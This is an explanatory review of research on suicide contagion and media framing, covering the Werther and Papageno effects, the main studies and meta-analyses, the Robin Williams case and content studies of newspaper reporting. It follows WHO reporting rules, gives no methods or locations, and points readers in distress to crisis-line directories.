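# Suicide contagion and media framing: the Werther and Papageno effects, reporting guidelines, and their bearing on AI training text

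## What suicide contagion is, and what a news report can change

Suicide contagion is an increase in suicidal behaviour caused by exposure to another person's suicide, either in person (such as the death of a relative or classmate) or through the media. Researchers call the media form the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after coverage of a suicide. Its counterpart, the Papageno effect, is a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people who got through a suicidal crisis. In *Preventing suicide* (2023), its guide for journalists, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year. A change of a few per cent in that number would be thousands of people, even though a news story has only a small influence on any one reader.

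This text follows the WHO's rules for writing about suicide, so it does not describe any method or place of death. A reader in distress, in any country, can call the local emergency number or find a crisis line through Find A Helpline or Befrienders Worldwide, two international directories. If a crisis line does not answer, the reader can call emergency services.

### Where the two names come from

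Johann Wolfgang von Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774. Its hero loves a woman who marries someone else, and he dies by suicide at the end. The novel sold all over Europe, and a rumour soon went round that readers were imitating the death. Goethe later wrote that some of his friends had thought they must turn poetry into reality, and that what began among a few had spread to the general public. The authorities in Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book. In Milan a parish priest bought up every available copy to protect his parishioners.

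The evidence for all this is thin. Thorson (1998), in *Självmordsepidemi efter "den unge Werther"* (Swedish for "A suicide epidemic after 'young Werther'"), searched library collections in Stockholm and found only a few reported cases. Some were linked to the novel by little more than a copy among the dead person's belongings, which is weak evidence because the book was so widely owned. He concluded that there may well have been a few imitative deaths but probably no epidemic. Nobody can settle the question now because no reliable count of suicides exists for the 1770s. Many modern papers still open by repeating the rumour of a wave of deaths across Europe.

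Responses to the novel are better documented, and they are surprisingly close to the modern debate. The bans and the priest in Milan kept the book away from readers. The playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wanted the ending rewritten, according to Thorson. Goethe left the story as it was but added a warning to the second edition of 1775, which Open Forum gives as "Be a man, and do not follow me." The Berlin bookseller Friedrich Nicolai went furthest. The Public Domain Review's *The Joys of Young Werther (1775)* describes his parody, published a year after the original, in which Werther lives.

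*The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) traces the idea in medical writing that press reports could spread suicide back to the nineteenth century. In *Suicide* (1897), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted that some individuals are open to suggestion but denied that imitation could change a whole country's suicide rate. He thought it at most hastened deaths that would have happened anyway, and that it was useless to forbid newspapers to report suicides.

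The American sociologist David Phillips reopened the question of whether people imitate suicides. By his account, researchers had mostly followed Durkheim for nearly eighty years and given imitation little study. In *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (1974), he reported that national suicide counts rose after front-page stories about a suicide, and he named the rise the "Werther effect" after Goethe's 1774 novel. He noted that nobody had ever established that the novel's readers imitated its hero, so the evidence for the effect comes from twentieth-century mortality statistics.

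Most later work agrees with him on the direction of the effect. Of the 98 original studies of newspapers, television and film that Domaradzki reviewed, 69 found an increase in suicidal behaviour after coverage, 16 found no effect, 9 had mixed results and 4 found a protective effect. This tally counts weak and strong studies equally, and journals may be more likely to publish positive findings than null ones, so it describes the published research better than it measures the effect.

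The second name is much newer and comes from Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. The bird-catcher Papageno becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost Papagena, whom he loves. Three boys remind him of other things he could do, and he lives. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek, Herberth and colleagues (2010) used his name in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, after finding that Austrian newspaper articles about people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them were associated with a fall in suicides. As with Werther, the name is only a literary label, and nobody has studied the opera's effect on its audiences.

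Writers use "Papageno effect" more loosely than "Werther effect", which can mislead. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues applied it to any protective impact of media reporting, and the WHO applies it to the benefits of responsible reporting in general. The four protective findings in Domaradzki's tally came from newspaper strikes, when the stories stopped, or from the adoption of reporting guidelines. A fall in suicides during a newspaper strike is good evidence that coverage matters, but it doesn't show that hopeful stories help anybody. The term is therefore best kept for the effect of stories about people who get through a crisis.

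### Four things that can differ between two reports

Suppose that a regional newspaper prints the following item, which is invented:

*A county councillor, aged 52, has died by suicide, her family said on Tuesday. The council has postponed this week's meeting, and colleagues have paid tribute to her work for local schools.*

An editor could change this item in at least four ways that researchers suspect make a difference. The table shows each change on its own.

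| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A short item on an inside page, on one day | The same words on the front page, five days running |
| Person portrayed | A councillor whom few readers have heard of | A singer whom most readers know and admire |
| Method detail | None | An extra paragraph on how she died |
| Framing | An extra sentence that gives a dispute at work as the reason and treats her death as the way out of it | An extra sentence that no single event explains a suicide, that her death is a loss to those around her, and that people in crisis can get help |

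Exposure is whether an audience sees a story, how often, and how prominently, regardless of what the story says. It is the easiest of the four to count, because researchers can look up a newspaper's circulation and the dates a story ran on its front page.

Domaradzki describes two theories of imitation that most researchers rely on, and they suggest why the person portrayed matters. In social learning theory, people pick up behaviour by watching others, so a vulnerable reader may come to see suicide as an answer to problems like those in the report. In identification theory, readers identify with someone in the story and follow that person's example. The identification can be "horizontal", with someone of the same age, sex or circumstances, or "vertical", with someone famous or admired. The councillor might therefore affect other women in their fifties, and the singer might affect almost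 anyone. The WHO lists both kinds of risk and adds that some readers are more open to imitation, including young people, people with mental health conditions, people with a history of suicidal behaviour and people bereaved by suicide.

Method detail is information about how a person died. It has its own heading because it probably affects readers in a different way from the other things a report can change. The WHO distinguishes stories that promote suicidal behaviour from stories that "model how to carry it out", and a flat, disapproving, unromantic report can still do the second. Removing the detail keeps that knowledge from readers, but may not change their attitude to suicide.

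Framing is how a journalist presents an event's causes, its consequences and the alternatives to it, and the approval or disapproval the report implies. In the table's last row, both versions report the same woman's death on the same page and day, and differ only in their account of what the death means. The category's boundaries are a little unclear. A helpline number at the foot of an article is information, but it also shows the reader an alternative, so it seems more useful to count it as framing. A large headline counts as exposure because of its size and as framing because of its wording.

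A recovery story, meaning an account of someone who had suicidal thoughts and coped with them, does not belong in the last row, although people often call it a change of framing. If the councillor had recovered from a crisis, the newspaper would be reporting a different event. Similarly, of the two remedies of 1775, Goethe's added line changed only the framing of the story, while Nicolai's parody changed what happened. Evidence that recovery stories help supports printing more of them, but it doesn't show whether better framing makes a report of a death less harmful.

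The central question is whether framing changes imitation when exposure is held constant. The person reported on and the method detail would have to stay constant too, but exposure is the main worry because in real newspapers it varies with everything else. A famous singer's death gets the front page and several days of follow-up, along with photographs, tributes and speculation about reasons. If suicides then rise, the cause could be the tone of the coverage or the amount of it, and the raw figures would look the same either way.

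The practical advice differs, though. If only the amount of coverage matters, editors should print less, and careful wording achieves little. If framing matters too, they can report a newsworthy death and still protect readers. The WHO recommends restraint in both amount and framing. It also cautions against flooding a community with suicide-related reports, even educational ones, which suggests that its experts do not expect good framing to cancel out volume. Developers of language models (the systems behind AI chatbots, which learn from large collections of text) face a similar choice, since they can delete harmful text from the training data or rewrite it to change its framing.

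### How researchers measure an effect on suicide

Most results in this field are rate ratios, meaning the suicide rate in one period or group divided by the rate in another. If 10 in every 100,000 people would ordinarily die by suicide in a year, and the annual rate after some event is 11.3, the rate ratio is 1.13, an increase of 13%. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means a lower rate.

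Suicides vary from month to month by chance, so researchers report the ratio with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. They usually use a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. *The Impact of a Widely Publicized Celebrity Suicide on Suicide Related Internet Search Activity* (2022) cites a rise of 8–18% after celebrity suicides, from a 2020 meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. As rate ratios, that range is 1.08 to 1.18, which is entirely above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise. But the interval accounts only for chance. If something other than the coverage raised suicides in the same weeks, the interval would be just as narrow, and it would be wrong to conclude that the coverage caused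 the rise.

Most of the studies behind such figures are ecological, meaning that they compare whole populations or periods without data on which individuals saw the coverage. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared suicide rates in each newspaper's main sales area before and after an article appeared, but they could not tell whether any of the people who died had read it. They describe their design as suited to finding associations, not establishing causes. A common mistake in interpreting such studies is the ecological fallacy, the assumption that what holds for a population also holds for the individuals in it. For example, suicides might rise in a region where a newspaper sells well even though none of the people who died read newspapers.

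An interrupted time series is a stronger way of using the same kind of data. Researchers take, for instance, five years of monthly suicide counts, estimate the long-term trend and seasonal pattern, and project both past the date of a widely reported death. They then compare the projection with the actual counts. This accounts for the possibility that suicides were already rising, or that they always rise in spring, but it doesn't rule out other causes in the same month, such as a factory closure. It also can't separate the effects of the person's fame, saturation coverage, method detail and tone, because they all occur in the same week.

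A randomised trial could separate the effect of framing from the effect of exposure. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of two versions of an article, identical except for the framing, so both groups would have the same exposure. With enough participants, the groups would also be alike in everything else, and any later difference between them too large to be due to chance would have to come from the framing.

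Suicide is a leading public health problem, but it is statistically so rare that a trial would struggle to measure an article's effect on it. The WHO's figure of 700,000 deaths in a world of about eight billion people is roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, or less than 1 per 100,000 a month. To reliably detect a rate ratio of RR, a trial with two equal groups needs a total of about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)² deaths, where ln is the natural logarithm, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a ratio of 1.13, that is about 2,100 deaths. To observe that many in the month after reading, researchers would have to enrol something like 270 million people. Recruiting only people at a hundred times the average risk would reduce the number to 2.7 million, but no ethics committee would allow researchers to show such people an article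 suspected of causing suicides.

Trials therefore measure something more common, usually suicidal ideation, which means thoughts of ending one's life. Participants report these thoughts on a questionnaire before and after reading. Far more people have such thoughts than die by suicide, and a change in the score after one article may fade within days. Fewer suicidal thoughts could plausibly lead to fewer deaths, but these trials cannot test whether they do. Population studies do count deaths, but researchers do not control who reads what.

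## How suicide rates change after a publicised death

### Front pages and national death counts

To test whether a newspaper story had raised the number of suicides, Phillips estimated how many would have happened without it. He averaged the counts for the same calendar month one year earlier and one year later, which accounts for seasonal variation and any steady rise or fall over the years. In his example, American newspapers carried a story on 1 November 1965. The United States had 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, so he expected 1,652 in November 1965. The actual number was 1,710, which is 58 more. When a story appeared after the 23rd of a month, he examined the next month instead, because he assumed that imitation lasts about two weeks.

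He did this for stories on the front page of the New York Times between 1947 and 1967. Suicides were above the expected number in 26 of the 33 months he examined and below it in seven. If the stories made no difference, each month would be like a coin toss, and 26 or more heads in 33 tosses come up about seven times in 10,000. But the average rise was small. His figures add up to about 1,300 deaths above an expected 50,000, or 2.6%.

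The rise was larger for stories with more publicity. The average excess was 25 deaths when the New York Daily News, then the country's best-selling daily, kept a story off its front page. It was 29 for stories that spent one day on the front page, 35 for two days, 83 for three and 198 for four. The last two figures are based on only three stories, two that ran for three days and one that ran for four. The four-day story was also about a film star, so these figures can't show whether the days of coverage or her fame mattered more.

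Averaging the years on either side does not correct for a rise in unemployment that lasts a single year. Suicides may increase that year for economic reasons, and the average will then be too low a baseline. Wasserman (1984), in *Imitation and Suicide*, suspected that prominent people were also more likely to die by suicide in such years, which would produce Phillips's result without any imitation. He extended the data to 1977 and controlled for the season, the average length of unemployment and war. The link between front-page suicide stories in general and the national suicide rate was no longer significant. For celebrity suicides alone, he still found a significant rise in the month after the death.

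Results for television news are less stable. Phillips and Carstensen (1986), in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide*, counted 1,666 suicides among American teenagers in the days after 38 televised stories from 1973 to 1979, 7% more than the 1,555 expected. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988), in *Clustering teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides*, extended the series to 1984 and found no significant association over the whole period. Teenage suicides rose after newscasts up to 1980 but fell after those from 1981 to 1984.

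Stack (2005), in *Suicide in the media*, analysed 419 findings from 55 studies of coverage of real suicides. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 BMJ meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, puts the share that identified a Werther effect at only 36%. This is probably a share of findings, not studies, because Stack analysed findings and one study can supply many. That may partly explain why it is so far below Domaradzki's tally, in which 69 of 98 studies found an increase.

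A low share of positive findings is also compatible with a real effect. In a region that normally has 100 suicides a month, a true rise of 13% adds 13 deaths. The monthly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so a study of one such month would detect a significant rise only about one time in four. More usefully, Stack found that the odds of finding a copycat effect were 5.27 times higher in studies that measured the presence of an entertainment or political celebrity, which agrees with Wasserman.

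### The 2020 meta-analysis

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated the size of the effect, which a tally of results cannot do, and gave more weight to the more precise studies. They searched the literature up to September 2019 and kept 31 studies that compared suicides before and after coverage of real deaths, over no more than two months. They judged 20 of these to be at moderate risk of bias and 11 at serious risk. The main results use only the 20, so they exclude Phillips's 1974 study, which was judged to be at serious risk.

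| Coverage, and the deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide, all suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| The same, entertainers only | 6 | 1.17 (1.12 to 1.23) |
| The same, other celebrities only | 8 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.12) |
| A celebrity's suicide with the method reported, suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Any coverage of suicide, all suicides, per extra article | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

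The 13% comes from the 14 studies in the first row, which had a median follow-up of 28 days. Later papers often attribute it to all 31 studies, as *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026) does.

The 14 results differ from each other far more than chance would explain. I², the percentage of the variation between studies that is due to real differences rather than sampling error, was 83.5%. The interval of 1.08 to 1.18 therefore describes the average across studies, and the next celebrity death could have a much larger effect or none. Some of the people counted as celebrities were mid-level or regional politicians whom most of the population would not have known.

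Entertainers' suicides seem to have about twice the effect of other celebrities' suicides, but the meta-analysis could not separate this difference from the difference between studies of one celebrity and studies of several. Studies of a single celebrity were mostly about entertainers and also gave a ratio of 1.17, while studies of several celebrities gave 1.08. Researchers may also be more likely to write a paper about a particular death if they have already noticed a rise after it, which would inflate the single-celebrity results. For an ordinary well-known person, an increase of 8% may be a better guide than 13%. Three of the 14 studies were about the American actor Robin Williams. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only one of them, the pooled ratio fell to 1.10 (1.06 to 1.15).

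The last row of the table gives the effect of one extra article about suicide. That effect seems close to zero, but it could still add up over many articles. If 20 extra articles appear and their effects multiply, the best estimate is 1.002 to the power of 20, which is 1.04, or a 4% rise. The same calculation for the ends of the interval gives 0.94 and 1.17, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a 17% rise, a range that includes the 13% figure for celebrities.

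Twenty extra articles is a large increase for these studies. In the three that used daily data from Taiwan and Hong Kong, newspapers carried an average of two to five articles about suicide a day. These studies therefore provide little evidence about saturation coverage, and most of them looked for an effect only on the following day. They also used broad search terms that counted harmful and helpful articles alike, so their results don't show that ordinary reporting is safe.

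The 30% rise in suicides by the reported method accounts for the whole 13% rise in total suicides only if that method normally makes up about 43% of suicides. In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, 430 of them by that method, a 30% rise in those 430 would add 129 deaths, increasing the total by about 13%. If the method normally makes up 25% of suicides, the same 30% rise adds 7.5 percentage points, and the other 5.5 must come from suicides by other methods.

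Shares above 43% do occur. In South Korea, the most common method accounted for 45% of suicides between 2003 and 2009, according to *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*. The calculation is only illustrative, because the 13% and the 30% come from different, partly overlapping sets of studies. Suicides by the reported method can also rise without any extra deaths, if people who would have died anyway choose the method they have just read about. The rise in total suicides is therefore the more important of the two findings.

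### One death in two countries

Researchers in several countries have studied suicides after Robin Williams's death in August 2014. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, used monthly US suicide counts from January 1999 to July 2014 to forecast the rest of the year. They expected 16,849 suicides from August to December, but there were 18,690. The excess of 1,841 is usually quoted as a rise of about 10%. The published figure of 9.85% is the excess as a percentage of the actual number of suicides, whereas the increase over the expected number is 10.9%.

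About three quarters of the excess deaths were by the method the press had reported. Deaths by that method, which normally make up a quarter of American suicides, were 32% above the forecast, and deaths by all other methods together were 3% above it. The monthly excess was largest in September, at 586, and fell to 204 by December. Fink and colleagues also tested their model on August to December 2013, when there was no such event, and it predicted those months well.

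Suicides stayed close to the top of the forecast range throughout 2015. Either the effect of the actor's death lasted much longer than anyone had supposed, or the American trend turned upwards in 2014 for other reasons and the model's estimate of the effect includes some of that rise. A change of trend could explain part of the increase, but is unlikely to explain all of it because the increase was concentrated in one method.

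Phillips's averaging also understates the excess when the following year's count is high, as it was in 2015. His method would predict the deaths in August 2014 by averaging those in August 2013 and August 2015, which gives 3,746. Fink and colleagues forecast 3,586. The actual count was 4,003, so the excess is 257 deaths by averaging and 417 by the forecast.

Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, applied the same kind of model to England and Wales. They expected 1,949 suicides from August to December 2014 and counted 2,051, a 5% excess that was not statistically significant. Only October was above its predicted range, and October 2013 had a similar peak. They concluded that there was no apparent rise, in contrast to increases of about 10% in the United States, Canada and Australia.

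A significant increase in the United States and a non-significant one in England and Wales do not establish that the effects differed. England and Wales have about a ninth as many suicides as the United States, so chance affects their monthly figures more. The predicted range for October was 355 to 435 suicides, roughly 10% either side of the middle, and a 10% rise in any one month was about the smallest the study could detect. The 5% increase in England and Wales may be real but smaller than the American one, or it may be due to chance.

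Pitman and colleagues can only speculate about the cause of the difference, if it is real. Williams may have meant less to British audiences. One of his best-known films took $0.55 per head of population in the United Kingdom and $0.84 in the United States and Canada, which is consistent with this but is a crude measure. British coverage may have been more restrained, although British journalists criticised it strongly at the time and nobody had analysed its content. Carmichael and Whitley (2019) pointed out in *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* that the American study didn't analyse the content of the coverage either. Restraint is also a doubtful explanation because suicides rose in Canada and Australia, where reporting had improved. Middle-aged men in distress may also have had better access to help in Britain.

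### Could something else explain the rise?

Durkheim held that imitation only hastens deaths that would have happened anyway. If it hastens them by a few weeks, the rise should be followed by a dip of about the same size. Phillips looked for a dip in the following months and found none, and American suicides in 2015 were high. This rules out fairly well that the deaths came only weeks early. Phillips conceded that he could not rule out that they came a few years early. No study of monthly counts can rule this out, because a dip spread over several years would be too shallow to see.

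Recorded suicides might also rise because coroners classify deaths differently, even if the actual number stays the same. A coroner who has just read about a famous suicide might be more inclined to record an ambiguous death as a suicide than as an accident. Phillips reasoned that recorded accidental deaths and homicides of the same kind would then have to fall as recorded suicides rose. He wrote in 1974 that he had found no evidence of this, but he left the analysis to a later paper. Misclassification can also lower the recorded number of suicides. English coroners were increasingly using narrative verdicts, which describe the circumstances of a death without assigning it to a standard category, and Pitman and colleagues suggest that this may have hidden a rise in 2014.

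Shared causes, such as Wasserman's business cycle, are a more serious worry, and the best evidence against them is timing. A recession raises suicides over months, and there is no reason for it to start on the day a celebrity dies. In Phillips's data, suicides were not above the expected number in the month before a story. Of the excess deaths in the month of a story and the month after, 98% came in the month of the story if it appeared in the first half of that month, and 47% if it appeared in the second half.

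South Korean researchers have since done this with daily counts. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, suicides did not change notably in the ten days before the news of a celebrity's death. They were about 16% higher one day after the news, though that figure alone could be chance, and about 29% higher on the fourth day. A slow economic cause does not fit this pattern. The increase varies a lot from one celebrity's death to another, though. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* adjusted for unemployment and found a significant increase in total suicides after only three of 11 incidents. There were about 65 extra deaths in the week of one of those three, with an interval from 23 to 108.

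Where a story runs also provides useful evidence that publicity affects suicide rates. Phillips found 16 suicide stories between 1956 and 1967 that were front-page news in New York but not in the Daily Mirror, Britain's most popular paper. After those stories, suicides in England and Wales averaged 2.7% below the expected number. After two stories that also made the Mirror's front page, they averaged 13.5% above it. Two cases are very few, and both deaths were sensational news. Still, if an international slump were raising suicides in both countries, we would not expect the rise in England and Wales to depend on whether the Mirror put the story on its front page.

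Hoffman and Bearman (2015) accept that suicides rise after celebrity deaths but deny that imitation is the reason. They report that other exciting events, good or bad, change the daily suicide rate in a similar way. They argue that such events disrupt everyday life and produce anomie, Durkheim's word for a state in which social norms lose their hold on people. If they are right, the harm from a celebrity's suicide comes from the shock of the news rather than the manner of death.

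Phillips had tested a similar idea, that grief for a public figure could explain the rise, by looking at suicides after the deaths of eight American presidents between 1901 and 1964. Suicides rose after five and fell after three, which is no better than chance. Eight deaths make a weak test, and Hoffman and Bearman's daily data should be better at picking up a brief disturbance. The same-method rise is harder for Hoffman and Bearman to explain, since a general shock wouldn't be expected to lead people to one method. They could reply that the shock drives people to suicide and the news influences only the method. Monthly or daily totals can't show whether people imitate the decision itself or only the choice of method.

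Publication bias probably makes the effect look larger than it is, but would not explain all of it. To check for this bias, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues plotted each result against its precision. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the average. Among the 14 celebrity studies, small studies with little or no effect seemed to be missing, and a test for asymmetry was significant (P = 0.01). Such studies may have gone unpublished, but the plot could also be asymmetric for another reason, for example if the smaller studies happened to concern more famous people. The tests for the same-method studies and the general-reporting studies were not significant. Pitman and colleagues' result for England and Wales, published a year too late for the meta-analysis, would have lowered the average slightly.

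Suicide rates rise after a very well-known person dies by suicide, and the average rise is more likely to be somewhat below 13% than above it. The causes are much less certain than the rise itself.

### A model that treats suicide as an infection

In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues at Columbia University (2024) use the mathematics of infectious disease to model suicide contagion. They divide the American population into people who are thinking about suicide and people who are not. A third quantity represents the memory of those who have died, which fades with time. In the 2014 version of the model, about 15.4 million people are thinking about suicide on an ordinary day, and each has about a 7.5 in a million chance of dying by suicide that day. That gives 115 deaths a day, or about 42,000 a year.

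People move between the groups for ordinary reasons, such as illness or the loss of a job, and also through contagion. Three contact rates govern the contagion:

- τ (tau) is the rate at which people already thinking about suicide come into contact with the memory of someone who died. It raises deaths.
- ε (epsilon) is the same rate for people who are not thinking about suicide. It raises the number who start to.
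- β (beta) is the rate at which people who are not thinking about suicide come into contact with people who are.

Shaman and colleagues fitted the model to weekly suicides and to weekly calls to the national crisis line, which they used as a measure of suicidal thoughts. After Robin Williams's death, τ tripled, β rose about tenfold and ε rose more than a thousandfold. In 2018, when two well-known Americans died three days apart, the rises in τ and ε were about half as large. In both years, all three rates had returned to normal after two weeks. The number of people thinking about suicide stayed high for longer, because some of those who had started continued after the contagion ended. This may explain why excess deaths can continue for months after most of the news coverage has ended.

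These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions and data. Shaman and colleagues assumed, rather than found, that contagion causes 10% of suicides in normal times. They based this figure on earlier research in which between 0.8% and 10.3% of suicides among young people occurred in clusters, and they acknowledge that a cluster is not the same as contagion. The thousandfold rise in ε needs similar caution. Calls to a crisis line may increase both because more people are suicidal and because newspapers and broadcasters have just publicised its number, and the model counts all these calls as suicidal thoughts. The model also cannot settle the argument with Hoffman and Bearman, because it assumes that suicidal thoughts spread from person to person.

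### Identification with the person who died

The usual explanation for the rise is that people identify with the person who died, either because they are similar or because they admire them. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues add that repeated coverage may make suicide look like a normal way to deal with difficulties, and that information about a method may influence what a vulnerable person does. They argue that knowledge of the method cannot fully explain the rise, because total suicides increase.

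The identification explanation can be tested. Phillips suggested in 1974 that prestigious people would have more imitators than others who received equal publicity, and that the people most like the deceased in sex, age and nationality would be most affected. The evidence on prestige is reasonably good. Wasserman found a rise only after celebrity suicides, and Stack found that studies of celebrity suicides were much more likely to report an effect. In the meta-analysis, the ratio was higher for entertainers, whom audiences may feel they know personally, than for politicians and other public figures.

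The evidence that similarity matters is much weaker. Williams was 63, so older men should have been the most affected. Fink and colleagues saw possible signs of this in the large number of extra deaths among men and people in middle age. But far more men than women die by suicide in any month, so the proportional rise is a better measure. Their counts give a rise of 11% for men and 10% for women. By age, the rise was 9% at 60 and over, 15% between 30 and 44, and 21% between 12 and 19, although the youngest group had few deaths. This pattern looks more like the effect of admiration for a famous man than of similarity to him.

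Emura, Kanata and colleagues (2025), in *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting*, tested whether similarity to the person in the report matters in everyday news rather than celebrity coverage. They collected 1,205 articles about 676 incidents from four Japanese national newspapers between 2012 and 2019. They then compared how many patients one Tokyo hospital admitted after suicide attempts in the week before each report and in the week from its publication. The sex and age of the person in the report made no significant difference to which patients were admitted, and neither did the type of incident, including whether the person was famous. There were some associations with the reported method, but their direction varied between groups of patients.

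This is slight evidence against identification by similarity. The hospital admitted about three such patients a week. The newspapers covered about two new incidents a week, so the "before" week for one report was often the "after" week for another. Both the small numbers and the overlap would make a moderate effect very hard to detect. The patients had also survived, and people who survive an attempt may respond to news differently from people who die.

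The evidence on prestige is better, but it too could be explained by exposure. Most of the celebrity studies in the meta-analysis recorded only whether a celebrity had died, not how much coverage the death received. Entertainers' deaths may have a larger effect because people identify with entertainers, or simply because more people hear about the deaths.

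## Which features of a report go with more or fewer deaths

Counts of suicides after a celebrity's death can't show which parts of the coverage matter, because they treat all of it as one event. To find that out, researchers read the articles and compare the number of suicides in the days after those with a given feature, such as a named method or a helpline number, with the number after those without it. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reports that this research finds further deaths most likely when the reports are prominent and extensive, when a celebrity has died, or when the reports describe the method or location in detail. The list doesn't include framing, which reporting guidelines cover at length.

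### How a content study works

Researchers begin with a codebook that defines each feature and gives examples. Most of the features come from reporting guidelines, because the researchers want to test whether the guidelines are right. Several people read the same sample of articles, mark each feature as present or absent, and revise the definitions until they nearly always agree. Then they code the rest. For the invented item about the county councillor, a coder would mark "occupation given" as present, and "method reported", "single cause given" and "support service listed" as absent.

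Researchers then give each article a score, usually the number of suicides in the newspaper's area in the week from publication minus the number in an earlier week. If eight people died by suicide in the earlier week and ten in the later one, the article scores +2, which counts towards every feature the article has.

The last step is to check whether articles with a feature have higher scores than articles without it. Some studies report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no association. Its square is the share of the variation in scores associated with the feature, so an r of 0.15 corresponds to about 2%. Other studies report an odds ratio. Suppose suicides rise after 50 of 100 articles that print a photograph and after 40 of 100 that don't. The odds of a rise are 50/50, or 1, with a photograph and 40/60, or 0.67, without one, so the odds ratio is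 1.5. Regression models can estimate the association for one feature while holding the other recorded features constant.

### Six months of Austrian newspapers

*Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, the study that named the Papageno effect, covers the 11 largest Austrian newspapers from January to June 2005. A search for the German words for suicide found 1,055 articles, and 497 remained after the researchers removed those about suicide bombings, passing mentions, metaphors and film listings. They took most of the features they examined from 15 reporting guidelines. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the week from publication with the rate in the week that began 14 days before it. They skipped the week in between because television or the internet might have reported the same news first.

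Of 45 features tested one at a time, 11 had significant associations with changes in the number of suicides. Chance alone would produce two or three, so some of the associations may well be real, but all are weak, with an r of 0.15 at most. Suicides tended to rise after articles that belonged to a run of reports on the same event, repeated public myths about suicide, referred to a suicide epidemic or described several unrelated suicides. They tended to fall after articles about a person who had considered suicide but not attempted it. In 2006, Jane Pirkis and colleagues had already found that Australian articles about suicidal thoughts were less likely than others to precede a rise in suicides.

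Several features that guidelines warn against had no clear association with suicides, including photographs, naming the person, attributing the death to a single cause and describing the method step by step. Front-page placement had no clear association either, but only 16 articles were on a front page. Suicides also rose after articles that quoted experts or gave contact details for a support service. The contact details probably don't cause suicides. Editors may print them beside their most alarming stories, or in weeks when suicide is already in the news. Similar explanations could account for any of the other associations, including those that agree with the guidelines.

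Because features come in combinations, the researchers also sorted whole articles into types. They used latent class analysis to find the smallest number of groups that would explain why certain features often appear together. Four groups fitted the data best.

| Type of article | Share | Typical content | Average change in weekly suicides per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide case | 72% | A short report of one death, often one of several on the same event | +0.03 |
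| Epidemiological facts | 12% | Research and statistics, several deaths, sometimes talk of an epidemic | +0.14 |
| Mastery of crisis | 9% | A person who thought about suicide and coped | −0.08 |
| Expert opinion | 8% | Prevention programmes, experts, support services, corrected myths | +0.13 |

The published text gives the shares of the "facts" and "expert opinion" types the other way round, but only the figures above fit the number of articles about prevention programmes. Ordinary reports of a death, which made up nearly three quarters of the material, were not significantly associated with suicides.

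The finding on mastery of a crisis is based on about 43 articles. A change of −0.08 means 0.8 fewer deaths a week in an area with a million people. The 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to zero, estimated from the spread of the scores and assuming the 43 articles are independent.

The articles were not independent, though. They all appeared within 26 weeks, and any two printed on the same day in the same area have identical scores because they are matched to the same deaths. The statistical tests treat the 490 scores as independent observations when there are far fewer, so the uncertainty is larger than the published figures indicate.

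The study also includes a test of whether exposure matters. In areas where more than 10% of people saw the newspaper, the suicide rate rose or fell by an average of 0.22 per 100,000, compared with 0.09 in the rest of the country. A difference in this direction would be expected even if newspapers had no effect, because rates vary more by chance in smaller populations. No newspaper's main area had more than 3.5 million of Austria's roughly eight million people, so the rest of the country was always larger.

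### Four years in Toronto

A Toronto study covered many more articles. Between 2011 and 2014, 13 publications circulating in the city carried 6,367 articles mainly about suicide, and 947 people there died by suicide. Researchers coded the articles against Canadian reporting guidelines and compared suicides in the week after each article with those in an earlier week, as in Austria. The table shows the results for some features from both places, without adjustment for the other features.

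| Feature | Austria: correlation with the change in suicides | Toronto: odds ratio of a rise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline says it was a suicide | −0.05 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.10) |
| Person is a celebrity | not tested | 1.28 (1.10 to 1.49) |
| Method in the headline | 0.05 | 1.36 (1.04 to 1.77) |
| Method described in detail | 0.05 | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.31) |
| Single cause given | −0.07 | 0.88 (0.76 to 1.01) |
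| Suicide called inevitable | not tested | 1.86 (1.02 to 3.41) |
| Suicide glorified or romanticised | not tested | 0.66 (0.36 to 1.21) |
| Public myths repeated | 0.13 | not tested |
| Support service listed | 0.10 | 0.82 (0.57 to 1.18) |
| Message of hope | not tested | 0.94 (0.74 to 1.19) |

In the Austrian column, only the figures for myths and support services are significant. In the Toronto column, a result is significant if its interval excludes 1.

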